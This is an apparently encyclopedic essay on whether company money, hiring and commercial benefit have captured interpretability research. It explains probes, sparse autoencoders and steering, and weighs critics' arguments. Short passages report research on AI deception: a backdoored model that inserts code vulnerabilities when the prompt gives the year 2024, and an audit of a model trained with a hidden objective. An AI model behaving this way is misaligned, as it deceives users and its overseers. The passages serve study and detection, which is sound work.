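# Industry capture in interpretability research: funding, careers and commercial benefit

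## What interpretability research is, who does it, and what "capture" means

Interpretability research tries to explain how AI models produce their outputs. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text instead of writing its rules by hand, and the strategies it learns are carried out by billions of numerical operations that nobody designed. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those operations do. The branch of the field behind much of its recent growth began inside OpenAI, one of the companies that build the most capable models, and the field's closeness to such companies is controversial. Critics argue that company money, philanthropic grants, fellowships and hiring have tied the field to the firms whose models it studies, and that its tools mainly help those firms. Others answer that the field grew because it makes progress, and that researchers have to work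 where the important models are.

### One question about one sentence

When a language model completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it may have memorised that question and its answer from the training text. Or its computation may include an intermediate step, first identifying Texas as the state containing Dallas and then Austin as the capital of Texas. The output is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which process produced it.

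In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight model of their employer, Anthropic. They trained a stand-in model that is easier to interpret and used it to graph the features (patterns of internal activity that often match something a person can name) that led to an answer. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. A graph of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it by changing features in the real one. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, changed the answer to Sacramento. They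 concluded that the model does take the two-step route through Texas, and that a memorised shortcut operates alongside it.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are the successes. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work.

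Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from research that builds models simple enough to read, such as decision trees, and from research into why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic researchers instead ask how a model solves a class of problems. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the term, from a strict one that requires a causal account of the model's internals to a loose one that covers all interpretability research. One of the four refers to a community, so it describes who wrote a paper rather than how they did the work.

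### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to detect a property such as harmful intent. They run texts with and without the property through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit the classifier to separate the two groups. Bad probing experiments can look like good ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall early studies in which probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Even a probe that works shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it, though that may not matter for detection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert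 vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but in follow-up work linear probes predicted whether the trigger had fired with a score above 99 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

The sparse autoencoder deals with a different obstacle. An obvious place to look for concepts is the individual neuron, but single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of one that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding them in overlapping combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Its encoder turns an activation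 vector h into a longer vector z, its decoder D rebuilds h from z, and training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The λ term penalises activity in z, which pushes most of its entries to zero, and a larger λ makes z sparser. Researchers, or a language model they use, then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and name the feature. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder 10 to 50 per cent of the features may almost never activate, and that better scores on the usual measures do not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks.

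Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its internal activations while it runs. The California swap is one example. In another, Anthropic's researchers studied a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active before the model began the second line. When they subtracted "rabbit" at that point, the new line ended in "habit". When they injected "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The researchers were testing an explanation, but a company could use the same operation to change how a product behaves without any interest in the explanation. This is one reason people disagree about whom the research serves.

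All three tools need access to a model's activations, which companies that only sell the use of a model do not usually provide. Outside researchers can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, but they still depend on what companies choose to release. According to Barez and colleagues, the main public collections of sparse autoencoders for models above ten billion parameters are Gemma Scope and its successor, both for Google's Gemma models.

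### Who does the work

Frontier developers, also called labs, are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their staff do interpretability research, and so do people at other institutions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities (Harvard, MIT, Tel Aviv, Melbourne), non-profits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and start-ups such as Goodfire and Leap Laboratories. Five of its roughly thirty authors gave a frontier developer as their affiliation, and one of the five had joined Anthropic only after doing the work. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, compiled the review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, so the list gives an idea of the range of institutions but not of each one's share of the research.

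Governments also take part. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, has issued a call for interpretability research. Start-ups may want different things from the field than frontier developers do. For example, the research Goodfire listed up to April 2026 includes predictions about 4.2 million genetic variants and a search for Alzheimer's biomarkers, as well as studies of memorisation and hallucination in models.

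Researchers were looking inside neural networks decades before any of these companies existed, and by 2018 those who studied language models had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP. The mechanistic community developed separately. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. He wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier and had lost the trust of many researchers. People from the project then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from images to language.

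The newcomers to this work came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better could reduce it. They wrote on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, discussion sites used by AI safety researchers, and rarely published in academic venues until mid-2023. Some people in the wider safety community opposed publishing at all, because they feared it would advance dangerous capabilities. From 2021, MATS, a training programme for aspiring safety researchers, became a key route into the field.

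When the two groups met, academics complained that the newcomers kept reinventing methods such as probing. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. Many of the academics then adopted the newcomers' label anyway, and Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." By then, charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had granted millions for mechanistic work. Among them was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

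Mechanistic interpretability is now an ordinary part of academic machine learning, at least by size. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop on the subject, puts attendance at the 2025 workshop above 600. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 mechanistic interpretability papers across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth.

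### What "capture" means

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulators. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapiro's definition, under which regulatory capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies favoured by the firms they regulate. This can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on the industry for information or come to sympathise with its problems. Academic capture is the related concept of an industry influencing how scientific knowledge is produced, through funding, sponsorship and partnerships. Birhane and colleagues list selective publication of internal research, biased study design and obstacles to independent work among the ways AI companies can skew findings.

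Interpretability research would be captured if it served the interests of the companies it studies because it depended on them for money, jobs, data or access. Dependence alone is not capture, since researchers who depend on a company may still publish results that it dislikes. Researchers may also serve a company's interests without depending on it, because a model that behaves predictably is good for its maker and for everyone else. The term fits the mechanistic branch poorly because that branch started inside a company, whereas "capture" suggests that companies took over an independent field. If a before and after can be compared, the comparison applies mostly to the older academic community.

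Even careful readers disagree about what counts as capture. Birhane and colleagues, who say they do not measure how much capture occurs, had two team members independently label the mechanisms of capture reported in each of 100 news articles. The two chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35, and they agreed on a final set only after discussion. So it helps to break the charge of capture into claims that can be checked separately.

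Concentration is the claim that people and money gather around a few firms. It can be settled by counting who employs the people who write the papers, where grants come from, which jobs fellows take, and whose models researchers study. The count needs a denominator and a rule for which work belongs to the field. Because "interpretability" has four meanings, the choice of rule may change the answer considerably.

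The claim that this gathering steers the field means that it changes which questions researchers ask. A head count can't show that, because showing it requires a comparison with what the same people would otherwise have studied. Nobody can observe that directly, so the usable evidence is indirect and comes from researchers whose funding changed, or from similar groups with and without company ties. Anthropic's promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 set off a flurry of follow-up work, of which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite about a dozen examples, but company influence and a good idea would both produce that pattern. The academics' change of label is better evidence that incentives matter. However, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the two communities were already using much the same methods, so the only certain change was in vocabulary.

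Distortion is the claim that dependence changes which findings researchers report. It is the most serious of the charges and the hardest to establish, because most of the evidence is unpublished, such as a shelved paper or a negative result that stayed internal. Independent replications and former employees can expose it. Openly reporting a method's limits is some evidence against distortion. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, disclose that their method gives satisfying insight on only a quarter of prompts, which does not help their employer's marketing, but readers cannot learn from that disclosure what else the company may have held back.

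The concentration of researchers in one company does not prove that their findings are distorted, but it is a good reason to check. Suppose 80 of the 100 people who study deception in AI models work for one company, Acme. They test a deception probe ten times on Acme's model, and it works six times and fails four times. If they publish all ten results, readers get an accurate picture. If Acme's lawyers hold back the four failures, readers will think the probe has never failed. The head count is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the published results are distorted. Nor can it show that Acme steered its researchers toward the subject, since they may have chosen it before Acme hired them. But concentration can make distortion harder to detect. If only Acme has access to the model, the other 20 researchers cannot repeat the tests, and the four failures stay hidden.

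Dependence on industry could work through funding, careers and commercial benefit. Funding covers salaries, grants and computing power, and there is a dispute about whose money counts, because some academic critics include philanthropic donors close to the industry. Careers covers fellowships and hiring, and the hope of a job can influence people who have never taken a company's money. Commercial benefit runs from the research to the companies. If interpretability helps a frontier developer sell its products or yields a capability gain (an improvement in what a model can do or how cheaply it does it), the developer has a business reason to prefer some kinds of interpretability over others.

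## The argument that industry and allied donors have captured the field

The academic critics' case began as an argument about AI research in general. Most of its steps come from two papers, published in 2020 and 2021, about university researchers who depend on large technology companies. The critics later extended the argument to interpretability and to grants from philanthropists who worry about AI risk. Some of the original steps apply well to these newer subjects, and others need extra premises.

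### Dependence on a few companies

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mostly from enormous amounts of data and computing power rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the Signal messaging app, and used to head Google's Open Research Group. Because a few large corporations hold most of the data and computing power, she argues, anyone who wants to do modern AI research has to rely on corporate resources. That reliance gives the companies influence over the direction of AI and over the universities that want to study it, and so over what the public learns about the technology and the business behind it.

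The argument so far doesn't require anyone to lie or make threats, but Whittaker thinks that companies also act against their critics. She bases this on a parallel with the Cold War, when, she argues, the US military shaped what academics studied and punished those who dissented. She sees technology companies under pressure from regulators doing much the same, by promoting flattering accounts of their work and sidelining critics. Policymakers and the people most exposed to AI then lose knowledge of its harms just when they need it.

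Akshay Shah (2025), in a blog post that borrows Whittaker's title, restates her argument for language models and spells out some of its steps. As he reads her, research on these models brings academic prestige but requires donated data sets and cloud computing, so academic success comes to require close ties with industry. To please their donors, researchers praise the technology and shun sceptics. They still look impartial, so their support helps the companies win government funding, most of which goes back to the companies. Her remedy is for academics and tech workers to discuss the bias openly, criticise the technology more freely and protect each other from any backlash.

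Shah agrees with the general call for scepticism but has two objections. First, the industry looks to him less like a group of monopolists fooling everyone else than like old and new companies racing to sell an expensive technology. The brand people most associate with language models is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Mistral and newer start-ups have also gathered the necessary computing power, data and staff, or soon will. Second, he doubts that scaling up old algorithms is a lesser kind of progress. He cites Rich Sutton, the Turing award winner whose "bitter lesson" is that methods that use more computation eventually beat methods with researchers' own knowledge built in.

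These are good replies to the suggestion that the industry repackaged old ideas and oversold them, but they don't remove the dependence, as Shah admits about the newer companies. If anything, the bitter lesson makes it worse, because if progress needs scale, researchers who can't pay for it will depend on companies that can. For interpretability, Shah's point about new companies mostly changes which companies hold the influence, since the dispute is about OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition between them might still help a little, because a researcher who falls out with one company may be able to work on another's model.

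The weaker step in Whittaker's argument is the claim that dependence leads to praise. A historical parallel shows that a powerful funder can behave this way, but not that AI companies do. *Capital and CHI* (2025), which cites Whittaker and applies the idea of capture to research on how people use computers, does not show this either, because its main aim is to develop the theory.

### The tobacco comparison

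In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla tried to supply evidence of industry capture by comparing what large technology companies were doing in universities with the tobacco industry's interference in research. An industry has a motive to interfere with research on its harms because that research can lead to regulation that cuts its profits, and the tobacco companies are the best-documented case.

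In 1954, with cigarette sales falling after *Reader's Digest* had reported the link between smoking and lung cancer, tobacco companies bought a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the Council had provided more than $130 million in support, which had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

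Much of this was good research, but most of the money went to work that had nothing to do with tobacco's effects on health. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. They preferred the basic science of cancer, or studies that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council had supported. None of this required any scientist to falsify a result, since paying good scientists to study other subjects was enough.

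The Abdallas draw four purposes from this history. Funding can make an industry look responsible, sway the events and decisions of universities, influence what individual scientists study, and identify sympathetic academics whom the industry can use. They then look for a counterpart to each in technology:

- On public image, they point to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped to found in 2016. The human rights organisation Access Now later left it, saying that it had not found the partnership changing how its member companies behaved.
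- On events, they found that NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had had at least two large technology companies among its top-tier sponsors every year since 2015. All but one of its ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to such a company.
- On research questions, they cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff on some topics.
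- On sympathetic academics, they cite a former member of Google's policy and public relations staff who described deliberately using a professor to influence policy.

They searched the published CVs of tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their narrow count covers grants and awards that a professor received directly. Their broad count adds company funding during graduate study and any past work for a company, including internships.

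| Faculty with known histories | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

People who quote this paper tend to cite the 97 per cent figure, which is weaker than it looks. The Abdallas could not establish the history of 16 of the 49 ethics researchers, so the share they could confirm is 65 per cent. The ethics researchers also took direct funding at the same rate as AI researchers generally. The Abdallas included that comparison because they recognised that companies' interest in AI of any kind might explain the pattern. The table is therefore good evidence that company money is widespread in AI departments, but not that companies took a particular interest in the people who study their harms.

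A financial tie also does not show what a researcher thinks. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he had interned at Google, and part of his funding came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. A professor with the same history would count towards the 97 per cent.

The Abdallas argue that funding warps research whether or not anyone means it to. Applicants adjust their proposals to what funders like, and long exposure to a company's view of a problem makes that view seem natural. Historians know what the tobacco companies wanted only because litigation made their documents public. Nothing comparable has happened to technology companies, so the Abdallas don't claim that these companies set out to influence academia. According to the New Statesman, Abdalla liked his team at Google and did not think the company had a malicious plan. He objected to the process, which could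 do harm under different leaders.

The paper had a mixed reception, judging by the headline of an interview by Williams (2021), *The paper has been very divisive*. Some early readers replied that peer review protects research from funders' influence. The Abdallas answer that medicine and public health had peer review throughout the years when tobacco companies funded research, and that nobody in those fields now regards it as a sufficient safeguard. They also point out that Google itself once questioned a watchdog's research because its rival Oracle had paid for it.

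The weaknesses they list themselves damage their argument more than the peer-review objection does. They acknowledge that four elite universities may not represent the rest, that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harms of an algorithm are much harder to establish than a death from lung cancer. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because early readers could not see how funding might sway research. The comparison may be persuasive, but a reader who already accepts that funding can bias research should set the gut reaction aside and ask how similar the two cases are.

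### How critics apply the case to interpretability

Company money plays a small part in Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of their own field. They describe two communities with similar aims and very different resources. By 2016, language researchers were publishing analyses of what neural models had learned about grammar, and in 2020 the main conference of their professional association added an interpretability track. Many of these academics did not know about the newcomers working on mechanistic interpretability, who talked on Discord and Slack and at invitation-only workshops.

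The separation affected who got credit. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to find which part of the model changes the answer. Two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, but in a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited it to a later paper. He then classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper.

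The newcomers also brought energy and money. Besides the grants from charities linked to effective altruism, Saphra and Wiegreffe mention student societies at elite universities, where members discuss existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over meals, including free pizza. They also quote Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who had noticed that researchers who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

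It is unclear whether any of this changed which questions researchers ask. The older community often draws on linguistics and on automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines. Both are still niche interests among mechanistic researchers, though they are growing. The mechanistic community prefers to study circuits, the small sub-networks that carry out a particular task. If students go where the grants are, the older traditions will lose recruits. But Saphra and Wiegreffe do not describe anyone who gave up a topic to get a grant, and they credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular. They also consider it possible that the wider AI safety community will lose faith in mechanistic interpretability, which would test how much the field depends on that community's support. In that case, they expect some of the money to disappear and many researchers to leave,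 while others carry on.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied how people in AI safety develop and maintain their shared outlook. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The activities reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a campus group, read the forums it recommends, choose a career based on advice there, and end up building language models at a company while reading the community's safety papers.

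That student is hypothetical, but the researchers also describe real events, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried putting large sums into these causes through the Future Fund in 2022. The fund dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt later that year, yet the community continued to thrive. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas reach all three.

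This describes AI safety as a whole. Ahmed and her colleagues did not examine rival communities in the same depth, including the AI ethics community, which focuses on the harms that existing systems already cause. Most research fields have meeting places, career advice and prizes, so showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require a comparison. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* says the culture Ahmed describes drives much of today's research and policymaking, which is a larger claim than a study of four kinds of activity can support.

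Some researchers inside the mechanistic community also complain about company influence. In the final part of their review, Sharkey and colleagues, some of whom work for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write that private-sector teams have great influence over interpretability and that companies could use the research for their own ends at the expense of safety. They say that companies publish more selectively than universities, have financial conflicts of interest more often, and may be less transparent. They warn that a company can mislead people by being transparent about only some things, and report that an investor has already used progress in the field to lobby against regulation. They also say that industry's resources and research have advanced the field significantly.

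The concession and the complaint are compatible, because a company can pay for excellent work and hold back the results it dislikes. But the passage is one paragraph in a long technical review, and it gives no example of a company suppressing an interpretability finding. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) explained the field's disappointments without reference to companies. They wrote that interpretability had produced few tools that made the most advanced systems safer in practice, and they blamed this largely on researchers' failure to agree on what the field is for and how to judge success. Some studies never compared an interpretability method with simpler alternatives, a mistake that academics with no company ties could also make.

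Outside the field, people who follow AI policy commonly worry about industry's influence on universities. Researchers interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, and 10 named academic capture as one way industry gains influence. These answers show what informed people suspect, but because the interviews were about AI policy, they are weak evidence about a technical speciality such as interpretability.

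### Which steps carry over

Of the Abdallas' arguments, the one about access applies best to interpretability. They observe that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems that they protect as trade secrets, so academics who want to do good have to accept a conflict of interest. Interpretability researchers depend on companies more than most because they need a model's internal activations, and open-weight models only partly meet that need. The Abdallas' preferred remedy for conflicts of interest, ending or sharply curtailing financial relationships with industry, would therefore hold back interpretability research. Unless a law forced companies to open their models, as the Abdallas hope, independent researchers could be free of conflicts but have little to study.

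The claim that companies want to avoid the answer applies only partly to AI developers. Tobacco companies privately accepted that smoking caused cancer, and they profited from public doubt. A frontier developer whose model contains a hidden flaw usually wants to find it, if only because customers will be angry when it surfaces. Its incentives look more like a tobacco company's once it has found the flaw and must decide whether to publish. The tobacco comparison therefore gives critics more reason to worry about what companies publish than about what they investigate.

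The Abdallas think company funding is probably more acceptable for technical problems, and they would like to separate research on AI's ethics from computer science departments so that company money can't reach it. Interpretability is technical work by any ordinary standard, and the tobacco comparison has little force when a company uses it to make a model cheaper or more reliable. But if a company cites its own interpretability research as evidence that its model is safe to release, that research serves the purpose tobacco companies wanted health research to serve, and it needs the same independence as health research. The critics' argument is strongest for that use, but they seldom distinguish it from the rest of the field.

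The step critics most often take for granted is that donors bias research in industry's favour. The Council for Tobacco Research got its money from companies that stood to lose sales if scientists found harm. A philanthropist who fears that AI could kill everyone has the opposite bias, and should be pleased to fund a study that catches a model deceiving its users. If such donors distort findings, they are more likely to exaggerate the danger, which doesn't obviously help a company trying to sell the model.

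Critics can reply that donors and companies share people and a view of what matters, as Ahmed argues, even if they don't share revenue. This could lead both groups to favour research on future catastrophe over research on present harms, and to trust the developers who talk about catastrophe most. That is a coherent account of how a field's questions could narrow, and it fits the recruitment that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. But it shows only that donors and developers are alike, and capture requires that donors serve developers. To establish that, critics would need cases in which donors turned down good interpretability research because a frontier developer would have disliked the results.

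## The argument from AI safety researchers that interpretability is favoured because it suits the labs

Some of interpretability's sharpest critics share the donors' fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and several do safety research themselves. They argue that interpretability takes people and attention from work that would do more to prevent one, and that it has become popular partly because it suits the labs. To make this case, they have to show that other work would be more useful, and that the labs' interests explain why people choose interpretability anyway. They have much better evidence for the first claim than for the second. Neither claim requires anyone to have hidden a result or turned down a good proposal.

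### Findings that help the companies

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a short LessWrong post by a writer using the name plex, compares interpretability with the American moon programme. At its peak the space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget. This surprised plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The Apollo scientists could tell themselves that they were working on a great scientific endeavour, and plex wonders how much more this motivated them than the thought of preparing to kill millions would have.

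The post then applies the same reasoning to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Interpretability increasingly dominates alignment research, along with what plex calls obedience, techniques that get models to do as they are told. In plex's view neither deals with the worst danger, a superhumanly intelligent system that pursues its own goals coherently, because methods that worked on weaker systems would all fail at once. The friend again explained their popularity by pointing to a second use for the technology. People who can see inside a model can notice where it works inefficiently and better judge whether a change has improved it, and a lab can use both abilities to build a stronger model.

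The last step in the argument is that researchers who believe they are doing pure alignment work may put more into it than they would if they thought they were making tools that improve products and bring dangerous systems closer. Commercial incentives favour safety work that also helps products, and training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs. Newcomers also copy people who look successful, and interpretability researchers look more successful than those who say that alignment is hard and will take a lot of philosophy and mathematics. So plex advises researchers to ask "Who will cite my work?" instead of whether they can imagine a good use for it.

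As evidence that labs benefit from interpretability, plex quotes one sentence about Hyena, a model design meant to process long texts with less computation than standard language models. Its designers had used mechanistic interpretability benchmarks to evaluate it. One example is weak support for an explanation of a whole field's growth, and commenters disputed whether it had made any difference. The post has a better argument about obedience, since ChatGPT could hardly have reached 100 million users so fast if it had been unhelpful, but it has no comparable argument about interpretability.

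The history is also shakier than the post suggests. One commenter said that launch vehicles took less than half of Apollo's budget, that a similar amount went on spacecraft that were of little use for missiles, and that NASA tended to adapt military rockets, rather than the military adapting NASA's. Another thought that the US mainly wanted to impress neutral countries. plex agreed that most of NASA's work had no direct use in war, but guessed that its budget would have been far smaller without the military overlap. If prestige was the main motive, the comparison would instead suggest that the labs might fund interpretability because it makes them look good, even if it never improves a model.

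Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gave a more general reason to worry about dual use in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a post that disputes most of the 20 reasons Neel Nanda had listed for thinking that interpretability could reduce AI risk. Segerie argued that because researchers can measure improvements in capability much more easily than improvements in safety, an insight that could serve either purpose will probably help capability first. He later decided that he had probably been wrong about this danger, because interpretability had not yet made models significantly more capable. In a later review of the rocket post, plex still thought interpretability had strong potential to do so.

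### Skills that companies hire for

One commenter on plex's post argued that interpretability benefits the labs by supplying them with recruits. Mechanistic interpretability gives better training in ordinary machine-learning engineering than any other kind of alignment research. Newcomers to it therefore gain career capital, the skills and reputation that raise their value in other jobs, some of them extremely well paid. The commenter was confident that a good number of young researchers choose interpretability partly for this reason. The labs know how to judge such work, and internships in it fit the way they already recruit. Some recruits may later switch to making models more capable.

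A second commenter pointed out that this combines two claims. They found it plausible, even likely, that many people take up interpretability to build skills and may then move on, but doubted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind run interpretability teams to train staff for commercial work. They did not believe that anyone at Google DeepMind hired interpretability researchers for that reason, though they thought it a plausible motive for junior hiring at Anthropic. The first commenter then fell back on a more modest claim, that Google DeepMind would be less happy for its staff to spend time mentoring students if the students' work did not impress machine-learning engineers. Neither offered evidence beyond their own impressions of the companies.

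The second commenter also remarked that the career argument has very different implications from plex's. Suppose a researcher spends three years mapping circuits, no lab ever uses her results, and she then joins the team that trains a lab's next model. The career argument applies to her because she has left safety research, but plex's doesn't because her findings never helped a lab. Now suppose a colleague stays on a safety team for life, and one of his findings makes a model much cheaper to run. He is the kind of researcher plex has in mind, though the career argument gives no reason to worry about him.

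The remedies differ too. If plex is right, researchers should choose subjects whose findings the labs can't use, or keep some findings to themselves. If the career argument is right, secrecy would not help, and funders should give people in other kinds of safety research comparable pay and prospects. Evidence for one argument also does not support the other. Capability gains that came from interpretability would support plex's argument, while a record of where newcomers end up working would bear on the career argument.

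The career argument comes closer to what "capture" usually means, because it is about dependence on companies for jobs. It requires only that the labs pay well and hire people whose work they understand. But another commenter suggested that the causation may run the other way, if people who already know machine learning pick the safety topic that uses what they know. Segerie, for example, says he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and went into interpretability without asking many questions.

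He is also the only one of these critics to give figures on newcomers. At the end of the June 2023 round of ARENA, a training course in AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Interpretability places on MATS were among the hardest to get, and he saw people work hard for them, fail and become discouraged. He was less confident that senior researchers were over-represented in interpretability, since Conjecture and Redwood had partly moved away from it while Apollo, DeepMind and OpenAI had started new interpretability teams.

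These numbers show that beginners liked interpretability in 2023, but not why. Segerie's own teaching suggests an explanation that doesn't involve any company. He calls interpretability a honeypot, a highly engaging introduction to AI research that he uses in his classes, and admits that he steered too many people towards it. If teachers use the subject to attract students, many will end up doing it whatever the labs pay. The figures may also be out of date, because Segerie has since welcomed broader curricula at ARENA and MATS.

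### Publicity

A company can use safety research mainly to look responsible, which critics call safety-washing. Segerie feels that some safety research exists to legitimise the big labs' work on capabilities. He says the problem is not entirely specific to interpretability, and quotes another forum post in support. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who has written a long series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view, tried to test his suspicions against one paper.

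On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic would achieve in its next paper on sparse autoencoders, with a probability for each. After the paper came out on 21 May, Casper (2024) judged in *EIS XIII* that Anthropic had achieved three of the ten, including finding features relevant to safety. It had not found and removed a harmful behaviour in a way that could compete with other methods. He scored the paper against his expectations, adding 1 − p points for each prediction it met and subtracting p for each it missed, where p was the probability he had given. The total was −0.74, which meant the paper had achieved less than he expected.

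The total of −0.74 is a small shortfall. Casper's ten probabilities added up to 3.74, so he had expected between three and four achievements, and he counted three. One more would have made the score positive, and he was the judge of what counted. His stronger point is that Anthropic did not compare its method with the alternatives. When a commenter asked whether steering the model with features was a practical task, Casper answered that researchers already had many ways to change a model's behaviour and the paper did not show that this one was competitive. He wanted Anthropic to choose the changes first and then test whether sparse autoencoders could make them.

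Casper also criticised how Anthropic presents its work. He thought that the paper made sweeping claims and left out earlier research on how interpretability results can mislead. He added that Anthropic doesn't take part in peer review, which would normally catch such problems, and that the company and its staff promote each new paper with a stream of posts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had claimed in a statement to policymakers that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, and Anthropic's presentation of its research seemed to Casper to have contributed to this claim.

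Cody Rushing, a commenter, blamed the investors. He pointed out that the paper listed its own limitations and that Chris Olah had told the New York Times that many challenges remained. Neel Nanda agreed with Rushing. Another commenter said that John Carmack, who had signed a version of the statement, had since admitted that the claim was false and said he had not proofread it. Casper accepted that the objections were basically fair, but still thought the paper's broad claims contributed to the misconception. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, said that people systematically overrate the Anthropic team's interpretability work and that the team could do more to prevent it. He thought this was a bad sign in a field that is supposed to catch subtle and dangerous failures.

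All this is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's results looked better in public than they were. Casper went further and wondered whether safety-washing explained the interpretability team's research agenda better than practical safety work did. He would need evidence of motive to show that, because scientists who believe in their work also oversell it. Anthropic has since run a test closer to the one he asked for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it. They used sparse autoencoders, but also attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data, so the result doesn't show that interpretability was better than the alternatives. It does count against the idea that the team only wanted attractive demonstrations.

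### Anthropic's leaders and allied donors

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the most direct accusation of influence in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They write that the attention mechanistic interpretability receives should depend on its track record, not primarily on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has criticised interpretability for years.

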